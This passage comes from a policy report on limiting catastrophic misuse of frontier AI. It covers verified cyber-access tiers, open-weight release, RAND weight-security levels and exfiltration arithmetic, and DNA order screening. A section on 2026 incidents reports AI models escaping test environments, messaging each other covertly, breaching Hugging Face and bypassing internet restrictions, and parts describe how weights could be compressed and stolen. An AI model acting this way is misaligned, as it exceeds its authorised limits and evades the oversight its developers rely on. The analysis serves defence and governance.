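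Purpose is much harder to verify, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out. Verifiers have to infer it from evidence about the applicant's usual work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks for more such evidence for more dangerous work.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may join | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
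| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a customer's or employer's systems, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 people each | Professional certifications or accreditation, published work or test reports, background checks |
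| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 people each | Authority to test such systems, reasons why the tier below is inadequate, in-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks. It sets no target for the highest tier. All three tiers prohibit extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, and none relaxes the biological safeguards.

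The limits on numbers make sense because attackers could steal any approved account. If 200 organisations each filled 75 places, 15,000 people would have access, and attackers who took over one account in 1,000 each year would get 15 accounts a year. Anthropic also requires most organisations that use access keys to replace them at least every seven days. In the cyber case where an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, that rule would have limited them to a week at most, unless they could also steal the next key.

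Vetting also can't show that a real scientist or security tester has harmless plans. The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases appeared to be trained researchers, and some would presumably have passed a qualifications check. A developer can't rely on the model to judge whether a verified user has permission for a particular job. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify "somewhat more readily than Opus 5". For its testing tiers, Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies largely on their word.

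Approval has to come with monitoring. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, and it may narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can withdraw access quickly because it runs the model and manages the accounts, but a tester will still have any working exploit they have already obtained.

### Who gets wrongly shut out

Verification favours people who already have the right documents. Persona doesn't accept digital IDs, photocopies or student cards. A new security firm may lack a certificate, a public record of discoveries or a registration at least a year old. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but not the higher tiers, however skilled they are. Some people will refuse to give a passport to a private company. SC Media reports that users have criticised Persona for retaining data and for its links to Peter Thiel,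 an investor in both Persona and Anthropic.

Access can also depend on where an applicant is located. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that the applicant could be forced to hand over access. The company is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on them can exclude a hospital's security team because of what their government might do. For Specialized Access, an electricity company outside the US also depends on a review that involves the US government.

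A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, and a banned user can appeal to Anthropic, but neither gets an independent decision. A developer could make unfair exclusions easier to detect by publishing how many people it rejects, for what reasons and in which countries, and by letting an external evaluator review a sample of rejected applications.

Defenders who are denied direct access to a model can still benefit when a partner company uses it for them. By August 2026, OpenAI had named 16 partner companies that use its cyber models on clients' systems, and the clients receive the findings but not the model (Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026)). OpenAI has also promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Working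 through a partner helps a small water company that could not use the model well by itself, but it also makes the partner responsible for safeguards, which vary from one contract to the next.

### When another company builds the product

Most companies that build on another company's model take no part in these programmes, and the model's developer may not know who those companies' users are. Snapchat's My AI, for instance, ran on OpenAI's technology, and users reported problems to Snapchat.

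The Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, examined this gap in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (February 2024). It found that developers put some safeguards on their own chatbots but required almost none of companies using the API. Developers generally recommended safety tools without requiring them, and outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone enforced the terms. Six months later, the institute's *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reviewed the public policies of six developers and concluded that none had made the recommended changes. The review couldn't show what developers did privately and is now two years old, but its four priorities are still a useful checklist.

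| Proposal | What it would require | Value against catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by users | A way for any user to report a problem to both the developer and the company that runs the product | Can expose a dishonest company, but an attacker won't report himself |
| Safety tools on by default | Filters on every product unless the developer approves an exception | The most useful of the four, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem |
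| Standard transparency reports | Figures on violations and enforcement, including those from companies using the API | Lets outsiders compare developers, but stops no attack directly |
| Clear documentation | Instructions that help companies install safeguards and follow the rules | Prevents mistakes by honest companies |

On filters, Microsoft came closest to the February proposals in 2024, when it reviewed requests to weaken its monitoring and allowed them only for seven narrow uses. The proposals went further by calling for a developer to keep access to the questions and answers whenever it lets a company switch off moderation.

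Anthropic has since adopted stricter rules for its verified cybersecurity users. A company approved for its own security work needs separate permission to serve customers and can be removed for serving them without it. In an approved "managed service", the company's staff operate Claude and the customer receives only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for products that customers can't direct, such as a fixed scanner, but not yet for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. These rules keep the strongest cyber capabilities away from people nobody has checked. They don't identify the users of an ordinary chatbot built on Fable, where the model's developer still has to rely on filters and on the company that runs the chatbot.

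Privacy arrangements could widen the gap again. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will store their conversations on cloud systems they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. But a reseller that hides its users may have the most reason to conceal what a review would find. A developer should offer such privacy only to customers it has checked, and should keep some way to investigate them.

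### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but the old one still works on every machine that has a copy. Companies that host open-weight models for others can monitor their own customers, and cloud providers can check who rents the chips (see the section on screening). Neither measure helps against someone who has their own suitable hardware.

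Users can also remove an open-weight model's filters and refusals. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder, so developers who plan to publish weights have most of their useful options before release.

Developers can test a model after altering it as an attacker might. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss was trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold. In biology, it might have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

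This is much better evidence than a test of whether the original model refuses. But attackers can keep working on a model for years after the test, using methods that did not exist when it was released. Comparing each model with the open-weight models already available also brings back the problem that the baseline moves.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering texts relevant to biological threats out of the data. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such texts and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering would do little against a group that already had the right documents and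 needed help understanding them.

These were small models, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Anthropic also says that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) can pass on dangerous abilities. If so, deleting texts about weapons won't be enough for developers who use it. Filtering is also less promising in cybersecurity, because much of the knowledge an attacker needs is ordinary programming.

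Staged release gives a developer time to find problems before publishing a model's weights. The developer can first host the model for several months, pay testers to attack it, and study how people misuse it. If anything alarming turns up, it can keep the model on its own servers. Staging helps only if the developer decides in advance which findings would stop it from publishing, and even a careful trial won't reveal what people do once they can remove the safeguards.

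### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting access to a closed model has little lasting benefit if an equally capable open-weight model soon appears. In February 2026, OpenAI expected many models with strong cyber abilities to be widely available soon, including open-weight ones.

The lag seems to be short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put it at about three months on average in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Both figures are for general ability, so the lag in cybersecurity or biology may differ. Both also predate the models discussed here.

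Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If those lags applied to it, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between July and December 2026. The restriction would then have kept that ability from attackers for three to eight months, except for whatever they could already get from the public version released in June.

Defenders can do a lot in that time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic through 2026 to repair flaws found by successive Claude models. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security says that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Once users install those repairs, an attacker with an equally good open-weight model finds less to exploit, though systems that nobody updates gain almost nothing. But the engineer also says Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as its predecessor on measures of bug discovery, so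 defenders need a new head start with each generation of models.

Delaying a model's release is still useful in biology, even though there is no equivalent of a software update that protects everyone within weeks. With the invented figures used earlier, if a model added eight expected deaths a year, a three-month delay would prevent two of them and an eight-month delay about five. If a successful attack could kill ten million people, the same delays would prevent about 2,000 and 5,300 expected deaths. Governments could also use the time to stock treatments or improve the screening of orders, which would reduce the danger after the delay ends.

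### The case for openness

The most immediate objection to restricted access comes from defenders outside the approved group. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, welcomed Fable 5's public release, telling Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Fable is not an open-weight model, so his argument supports broad access more than it supports public weights. But public weights widen access further, because they also reach defenders whom a developer can't verify or won't serve. They also let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending its patients' records to anyone.

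Researchers also benefit from open-weight models because they can inspect a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and test its safeguards without risking their accounts. For their study, O'Brien and colleagues needed to choose the models' training data and alter their weights, neither of which a hosted model would have allowed. Special access for researchers can provide some of these benefits, but the developer then chooses who may investigate its product.

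Open weights also let smaller companies compete without paying a rival for every request, and they limit the power of the few firms and governments that control the closed models. That concentration of power is a serious concern. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations at first, and it reviews the most sensitive applications with the US government. A change in American policy could cut off a foreign defender who relies on a hosted model, but not one who has downloaded the weights.

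For most models these benefits easily justify publishing the weights, because even an altered version would add little to what an attacker can already get. The difficult cases are models that could cross a capability threshold once someone removes their safeguards. In cybersecurity, a reasonable compromise is to withhold the weights while defenders use the model to repair widely used software, then publish them when the model would give attackers little further help. A model that could help a small group spread a transmissible disease should stay closed, because the people it endangers can't be patched as software can. Its developer should then give outside researchers and foreign defenders supervised access, with a right of appeal to someone outside the company.

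## Protecting the model and the place where it is built

Classifiers, identity checks and account bans all run on the developer's own systems. Anyone who copies the weights onto other machines avoids those safeguards and can train the refusals out of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the main reference on the subject, from the US research organisation RAND, points out that a thief would also need only the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running a leading model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

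The thief may also get more than the public product offers. For example, anyone who stole the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 would also have Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares them. Someone other than the thief may misuse the model, because thieves can sell a copy or lose control of it. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### What a developer has to protect

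| Asset | What an attacker could do with it | Why it is hard to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without safeguards | Servers use them every time someone sends a request |
| Training data | Plant material that corrupts the model | Much of it comes from the public internet |
| Code and know-how | Build a comparable model sooner and more cheaply | It exists in documents, conversations and people's memories |
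| Test environments | Use a model whose safeguards are off, or move from there into other systems | Testers have to give the model tools |
| Staff accounts | Pass as an employee who already has access | One person's mistake may be enough |
| Suppliers | Tamper with chips, software or services before delivery | The developer doesn't control them |

RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they are easier to guard than the rest. The file is very large, and most people who work with a model never need to read it directly. Know-how is much harder to contain because an engineer can memorize it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole methods two years ahead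 of their own would need about an eighth as much computing power. This would help a state or a rival company far more than a small group, which could not afford to train a leading model anyway.

RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including stolen passwords, tampered equipment and bribed employees. It warns that a strong defence against one doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. A company with excellent software security can still have its model stolen from a second copy it forgot about.

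### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker that a system at that level would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Limited access to the weights, two-step login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers and never on laptops, tests by an outside security firm, a response team on call at all hours |
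| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights even by authorised staff, two people to approve sensitive changes, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that shield the weights while the model runs, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who has access, very few permitted suppliers |

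RAND estimated the minimum measures for each level largely from interviews with 32 experts and does not present them as a formal standard. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels are therefore a much more dependable guide than the upper ones.

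SL3 is a reasonable minimum for a model that could help the small group imagined in the first section make a biological weapon, because that group would be no stronger than the attackers SL3 covers. It might still be too low if a state stole the model and the copy then leaked. Attackers are also improving. RAND assessed them in 2024, two years before Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network. A criminal gang with a similar model might manage some operations that RAND expected only from states.

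SL3 differs from lower levels mainly in guarding against theft by employees. Staff use the weights through software that lets them run or train the model but not copy it. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Some of its experts wanted to limit any access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, two would fail together one time in 100 and four one time in 10,000. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off three of four layers, an attacker needs only to take over that account and defeat the fourth layer.

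### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A developer can limit how much data leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a 2026 paper on compressing models' answers, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can steal more than that, whatever method they use. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 GB and the link lets out 10 GB a day. Suppose also that the security team has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of noticing the theft on any given day.

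Days needed = size of the file ÷ daily cap

Chance of detection = 1 − 0.95^(days needed)

| File to steal | Daily cap | Time needed | Chance of detection before the theft is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 10 GB | 100 days | 99% |
| 250 GB | 10 GB | 25 days | 72% |
| 62.5 GB | 10 GB | 6 days | 27% |
| 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 10 days | 40% |
| 62.5 GB | 100 GB | 15 hours | 3% |
| 62.5 GB | 1 GB | 63 days | 96% |

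*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could make the file at least 16 times smaller with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to steal it from months to days. The main result comes from a model far smaller than the leading ones, though there were signs that larger models shrink even more easily. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. A developer that wants 100 days' warning for the one-terabyte file should therefore set the cap at about 0.6 GB a day rather than 10 GB.

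Such a low cap is practical for a model that only employees use. One of RAND's examples is a research server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so even the 62.5 GB file would take nearly 18 years to send. It is impractical for a popular chatbot, which has to send out far more data. In one of Brown and colleagues' scenarios, the average user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so 100 million users would receive three terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example. Even if the developer compressed the text tenfold, 300 GB would leave every day. This probably explains why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to customers.

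*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which the strongest model sends only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. Thieves could still take the weaker model, but the stronger one would operate under a much tighter cap on outgoing data.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from leaving with a copy on a storage device, so it has to be combined with searches and locked rooms. Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding an identifying mark in the weights, which takes few resources and is fairly hard to remove. The mark helps a developer prove where a stolen copy came from, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the copy.

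### Where the developers stand

The leading companies mostly keep secret how well they meet these levels. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker from the SL5 Task Force said the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Companies describe some of their measures, such as Anthropic's controls against theft of Claude Opus 4.6, but a list of controls doesn't show which attackers they would stop.

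The leading developers are probably at SL4 or lower. The task force, a non-profit group that drew on security staff from those companies, wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and a company that was already there would hardly need such a plan. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

No outside body appears to have published a rating of a leading developer on RAND's scale. RAND separately studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and identified four things that make such rules work: capable institutions to run them, clear requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement. AI has plenty of written requirements but much less of the other three (see the section on legal duties).

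Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defences from attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the security level itself. A developer could publish the level it claims for each model, and name the external evaluator that tested the claim, without revealing those details.

### What the standards require

Most published standards are broader than RAND's scale and less demanding. They cover the whole process of building an AI system but don't specify what kind of attacker a compliant company should be able to stop.

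*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A), by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, adds AI-specific practices to SP 800-218, NIST's general guide to writing secure software. NIST intends organisations to use the two together. The general guide sets out practices for preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, building software with few flaws, and fixing flaws found later. The AI supplement extends the protection against tampering to weights and training data, and includes checking data for signs of tampering before training. It is for companies that buy AI systems as well as those that build them, so a buyer can use it as a list of questions for a supplier. NIST wrote it to support Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

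The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint guidelines for secure AI system development in November 2023. The guidelines divide the work into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Like NIST's supplement, they are voluntary.

The European standards body ETSI built on those guidelines and on a UK code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports that the first version, a technical specification, had 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions that an organisation can track. They include evaluating threats, tracking assets and making people responsible for the system. ETSI also added the end of a system's life as a fifth stage to the four in the joint guidelines. This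 matters for dangerous models because a retired model's weights are still just as useful to a thief, and a company may guard them less carefully once the model is out of use.

In December 2025 that specification became a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to CADE, a digital policy project, the standard has a stronger status than its predecessor because national standards organisations reviewed and approved it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. These are useful, but a company could probably meet them and still lose its model weights to a capable criminal group.

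The most demanding document of 2026 is the task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March. It is designed for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main requirement is an isolated network containing a smaller "weight enclave" for the most sensitive models. Only approved and digitally signed software runs in the enclave, and hardware limits what can leave it. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features, because a company has to start on them well before it needs them.

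Much of what all these documents ask for is ordinary good practice that a bank would recognise.

| Task | Ordinary software security | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding stored files | Encrypt them, limit access and keep logs | Prevent authorised staff from copying the weights, and limit outgoing data |
| Checking what comes in | Test software and confirm its origin | Screen training data for material planted to corrupt the model |
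| Watching customers | Block stolen passwords and unusual logins | Look for users who copy the model's abilities through its answers |
| Securing hardware | Update servers and control who can touch them | Protect the weights inside the chips, where they have to be unencrypted during computation |
| Insider threats | Vet and monitor employees | Treat the model as a possible insider |

Companies know how to implement nearly all the measures in the middle column. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that these foundations matter, because none of the specialised measures works well without them. The measures in the right-hand column are less settled. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably detects training data planted by a sophisticated attacker, so they require developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it. They also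 find that current commercial AI chips do not meet the requirements of SL5.

### When models under test reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. Anthropic disclosed similar failures the same month. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

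These incidents were containment failures rather than misuse by people. Nobody asked the models to attack a real company. OpenAI's models searched elsewhere for material that would help solve their test problems. The incidents belong in an account of misuse because a human intruder could exploit the same failures in the developers' defences.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to follow those failures in order.

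| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet | A team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had already taken over | Staff took the service offline and added restrictions |
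| 7 July | Began new cyber tests | OpenAI allowed the tests to resume |
| 8–13 July | Found another unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–21 July | | OpenAI found suspicious activity, warned Hugging Face and made the incident public |

Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI spotted it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The alert on 27 June is the clearest example, because the tool worked and the responders traced the activity to the right test. The 5% daily chance of detection in the theft example is therefore too high unless it also includes the chance that somebody acts on an alert.

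OpenAI took 11 days to detect the activity that began on 8 July. A thief copying the 62.5 GB file under a cap of 10 GB a day would have finished in about six days. The models were looking for help with their tests, not trying to steal weights, but a human intruder on the same network could have used the same delay to steal the weights.

Testers had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says that the protections on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The strongest and least restricted version of a model was therefore running under weaker oversight than the public version. A test environment needs stronger isolation than a product does, as well as a separate system to monitor the model.

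OpenAI's first repairs, on 5 and 6 July, closed the known routes, but the models found a new one within days. The company later promised tighter network controls, regular automated security tests, better alerts, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central team for responding to incidents. It also concluded that its security controls should be independent of one another, as RAND had recommended two years earlier. OpenAI also plans more training to discourage such behaviour, because it considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

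These measures did not immediately solve the problem. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed another internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Anthropic had taken a similar step in August, when it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

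Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, for an independent analysis but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in but not the May messages or the June alert, which best show how the company responds to a warning.

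Security standards do not yet fully address this kind of failure either. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, and they think many defences against state attackers would also help. But their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for a misbehaving model.

### What stronger security costs

The lower levels cost little compared with training a leading model. Security begins to slow research at SL3, where sensitive changes have to wait for a security review and engineers can no longer use some popular debugging tools because they give full access to the weights. RAND also suggests that at least 5% of a company's staff should work on security.

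SL5 would greatly change how a developer works. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the network has no connection to the outside world, so a company could use a model there for its own research but could not sell access to it. Each enclave must be in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted storage devices. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND would allow a connected copy for customers but thought that protecting it to SL5 needed more research. For now, the strongest protection is available only for models that the public can't use, although the weights of a model that anyone can use are just as worth stealing.

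A developer can limit the cost by reserving the strictest measures for models with dangerous abilities that open-weight models still lack.

Vetting also places a burden on staff. At SL3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add interviews with references, close monitoring and restrictions that continue after an employee leaves, all graded by how much access the person has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel and communication in the highest levels of protection for know-how. Some researchers would refuse to work under such conditions, and vetting will probably be hardest on those with family in countries that might put pressure on them. A developer should give few people access, partly so that fewer have to undergo this scrutiny.

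Even then, a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest the private sector can manage and leave open whether it is good enough. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the US think tank IFP.

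So a company probably cannot stop a determined state on its own, but that is a weak argument against SL3 or SL4. Criminals, terrorists and dishonest employees are more numerous than top-priority state operations, and a company can do a great deal about them without help. A state can also run only a limited number of its best operations. Making a theft slower and more expensive may lead the state to choose another target, or give the developer time to notice.

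Government help also makes a company more dependent on its government. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts as one way to get better vetting. A company in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Department of War might struggle to get such help. RAND adds that a developer will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it.

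## Screening what an attacker needs besides the model

Someone with a stolen or downloaded model still has to turn its advice into a weapon. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and sometimes the help of a commercial laboratory. A supplier can check orders without knowing which model the buyer consulted, so the check works just as well against people who use open-weight models or textbooks.

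In the earlier example of a group facing three barriers, a model raised the overall chance of success from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000. Suppose the group can get past the operational barrier only by ordering a particular material, and screening stops nine in ten of the orders that would otherwise succeed. The group's overall chance then falls to one in 2,000, half of what it was without the model or screening.

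Most work on screening concerns synthetic DNA, which companies make to order and ship to laboratories. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed that this technology was dual-use. In 2009, DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop voluntary safeguards.

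Screening DNA orders does not stop an attacker who takes a pathogen from nature or steals one from a laboratory. Sentinel Bio, a US non-profit that works on DNA security, is therefore starting a programme on live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories, as Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

### How a supplier checks an order

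Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous virus for vaccine research. The supplier confirms that the customer and institution are real. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. This gene matches one, so the software refers the order to a specialist, who asks what the laboratory wants it for. If the answer is convincing, the supplier makes the DNA. If not, it refuses and should report the order to the authorities.

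The specialist is essential because many legitimate laboratories study dangerous organisms, so a match alone is weak evidence of bad intent. A supplier has an advantage over a chatbot's developer because it can wait several days for an answer and has a delivery address to check.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order. Investigators can then trace a dangerous sequence that the software missed, and buyers who know this may be less willing to order one. But the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) warned in a letter to the White House science office that suppliers might not keep these records or check their customers thoroughly.

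### AI-designed proteins

Screening software works best when a dangerous order resembles something already in its database. AI tools can design a protein that does the same job as a known toxin but has a different sequence. To test how well screening detects such proteins, a team led by Microsoft scientists used publicly available AI software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening programs (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

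The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins. The researchers worked with the programs' developers on a fix. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work.

The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so the 97% depends on predictions about which variants would work. Some of the variants they set aside as unlikely to work might also be dangerous. The study also covered only single proteins. Making a weapon takes much more than making a working protein, and making a transmissible virus is much harder. The study does show that several programs can share a weakness, and that their developers can repair much of it once somebody finds it.

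Monrad and his co-authors report that many current screening procedures may be inadequate against AI agents without further updates. Their organisation has long championed screening, but they acknowledge that it could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it a lower priority.

### Why screening most of the market isn't enough

Screening costs money and delays some orders. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, points out that suppliers who skip it may win the sale (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A malicious buyer can also use those suppliers to avoid screening.

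In the invented market below, ten suppliers sell DNA, and each one that screens catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of stopping a buyer who picks a supplier at random | Chance of stopping a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 72% | 0% |
| 9 of 10 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who knows the market can still buy from the tenth. Measuring coverage by sales can hide this gap. If the suppliers that didn't screen sold only 1% of all DNA, 99% of orders would be screened, but the informed buyer would still succeed.

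Universal screening isn't sufficient either if a refused buyer can try another supplier. If the suppliers' mistakes were independent, a buyer who approached all ten would have a 65% chance of getting past at least one. Suppliers therefore have to report refusals to the authorities, or to each other, quickly enough to stop the next attempt.

Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are close to the first row of the table. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through, so they would have to pick at random. This secrecy helps while coverage is incomplete, but in the example 28% of dangerous orders would still succeed at the first attempt.

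### The US policy and its gap

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy to replace a 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software verified by NIST, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and their software with simulated attacks.

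Violating the policy can immediately cost a researcher's institution its funding and make it ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main weakness is that it requires federally funded buyers, such as universities, to use certified suppliers but doesn't restrict a terrorist group with its own money. Certified suppliers may choose to screen private customers too, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to. The policy could still help indirectly by giving suppliers a commercial reason to install good software. It can't close the gap in the table's last column, and a future president could revise it.

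### The June letter and the bills in Congress

An open letter to legislators in June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, aimed to close that gap. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. The original 69 signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and executives of DNA companies. They asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and screening by makers of the machines that produce it.

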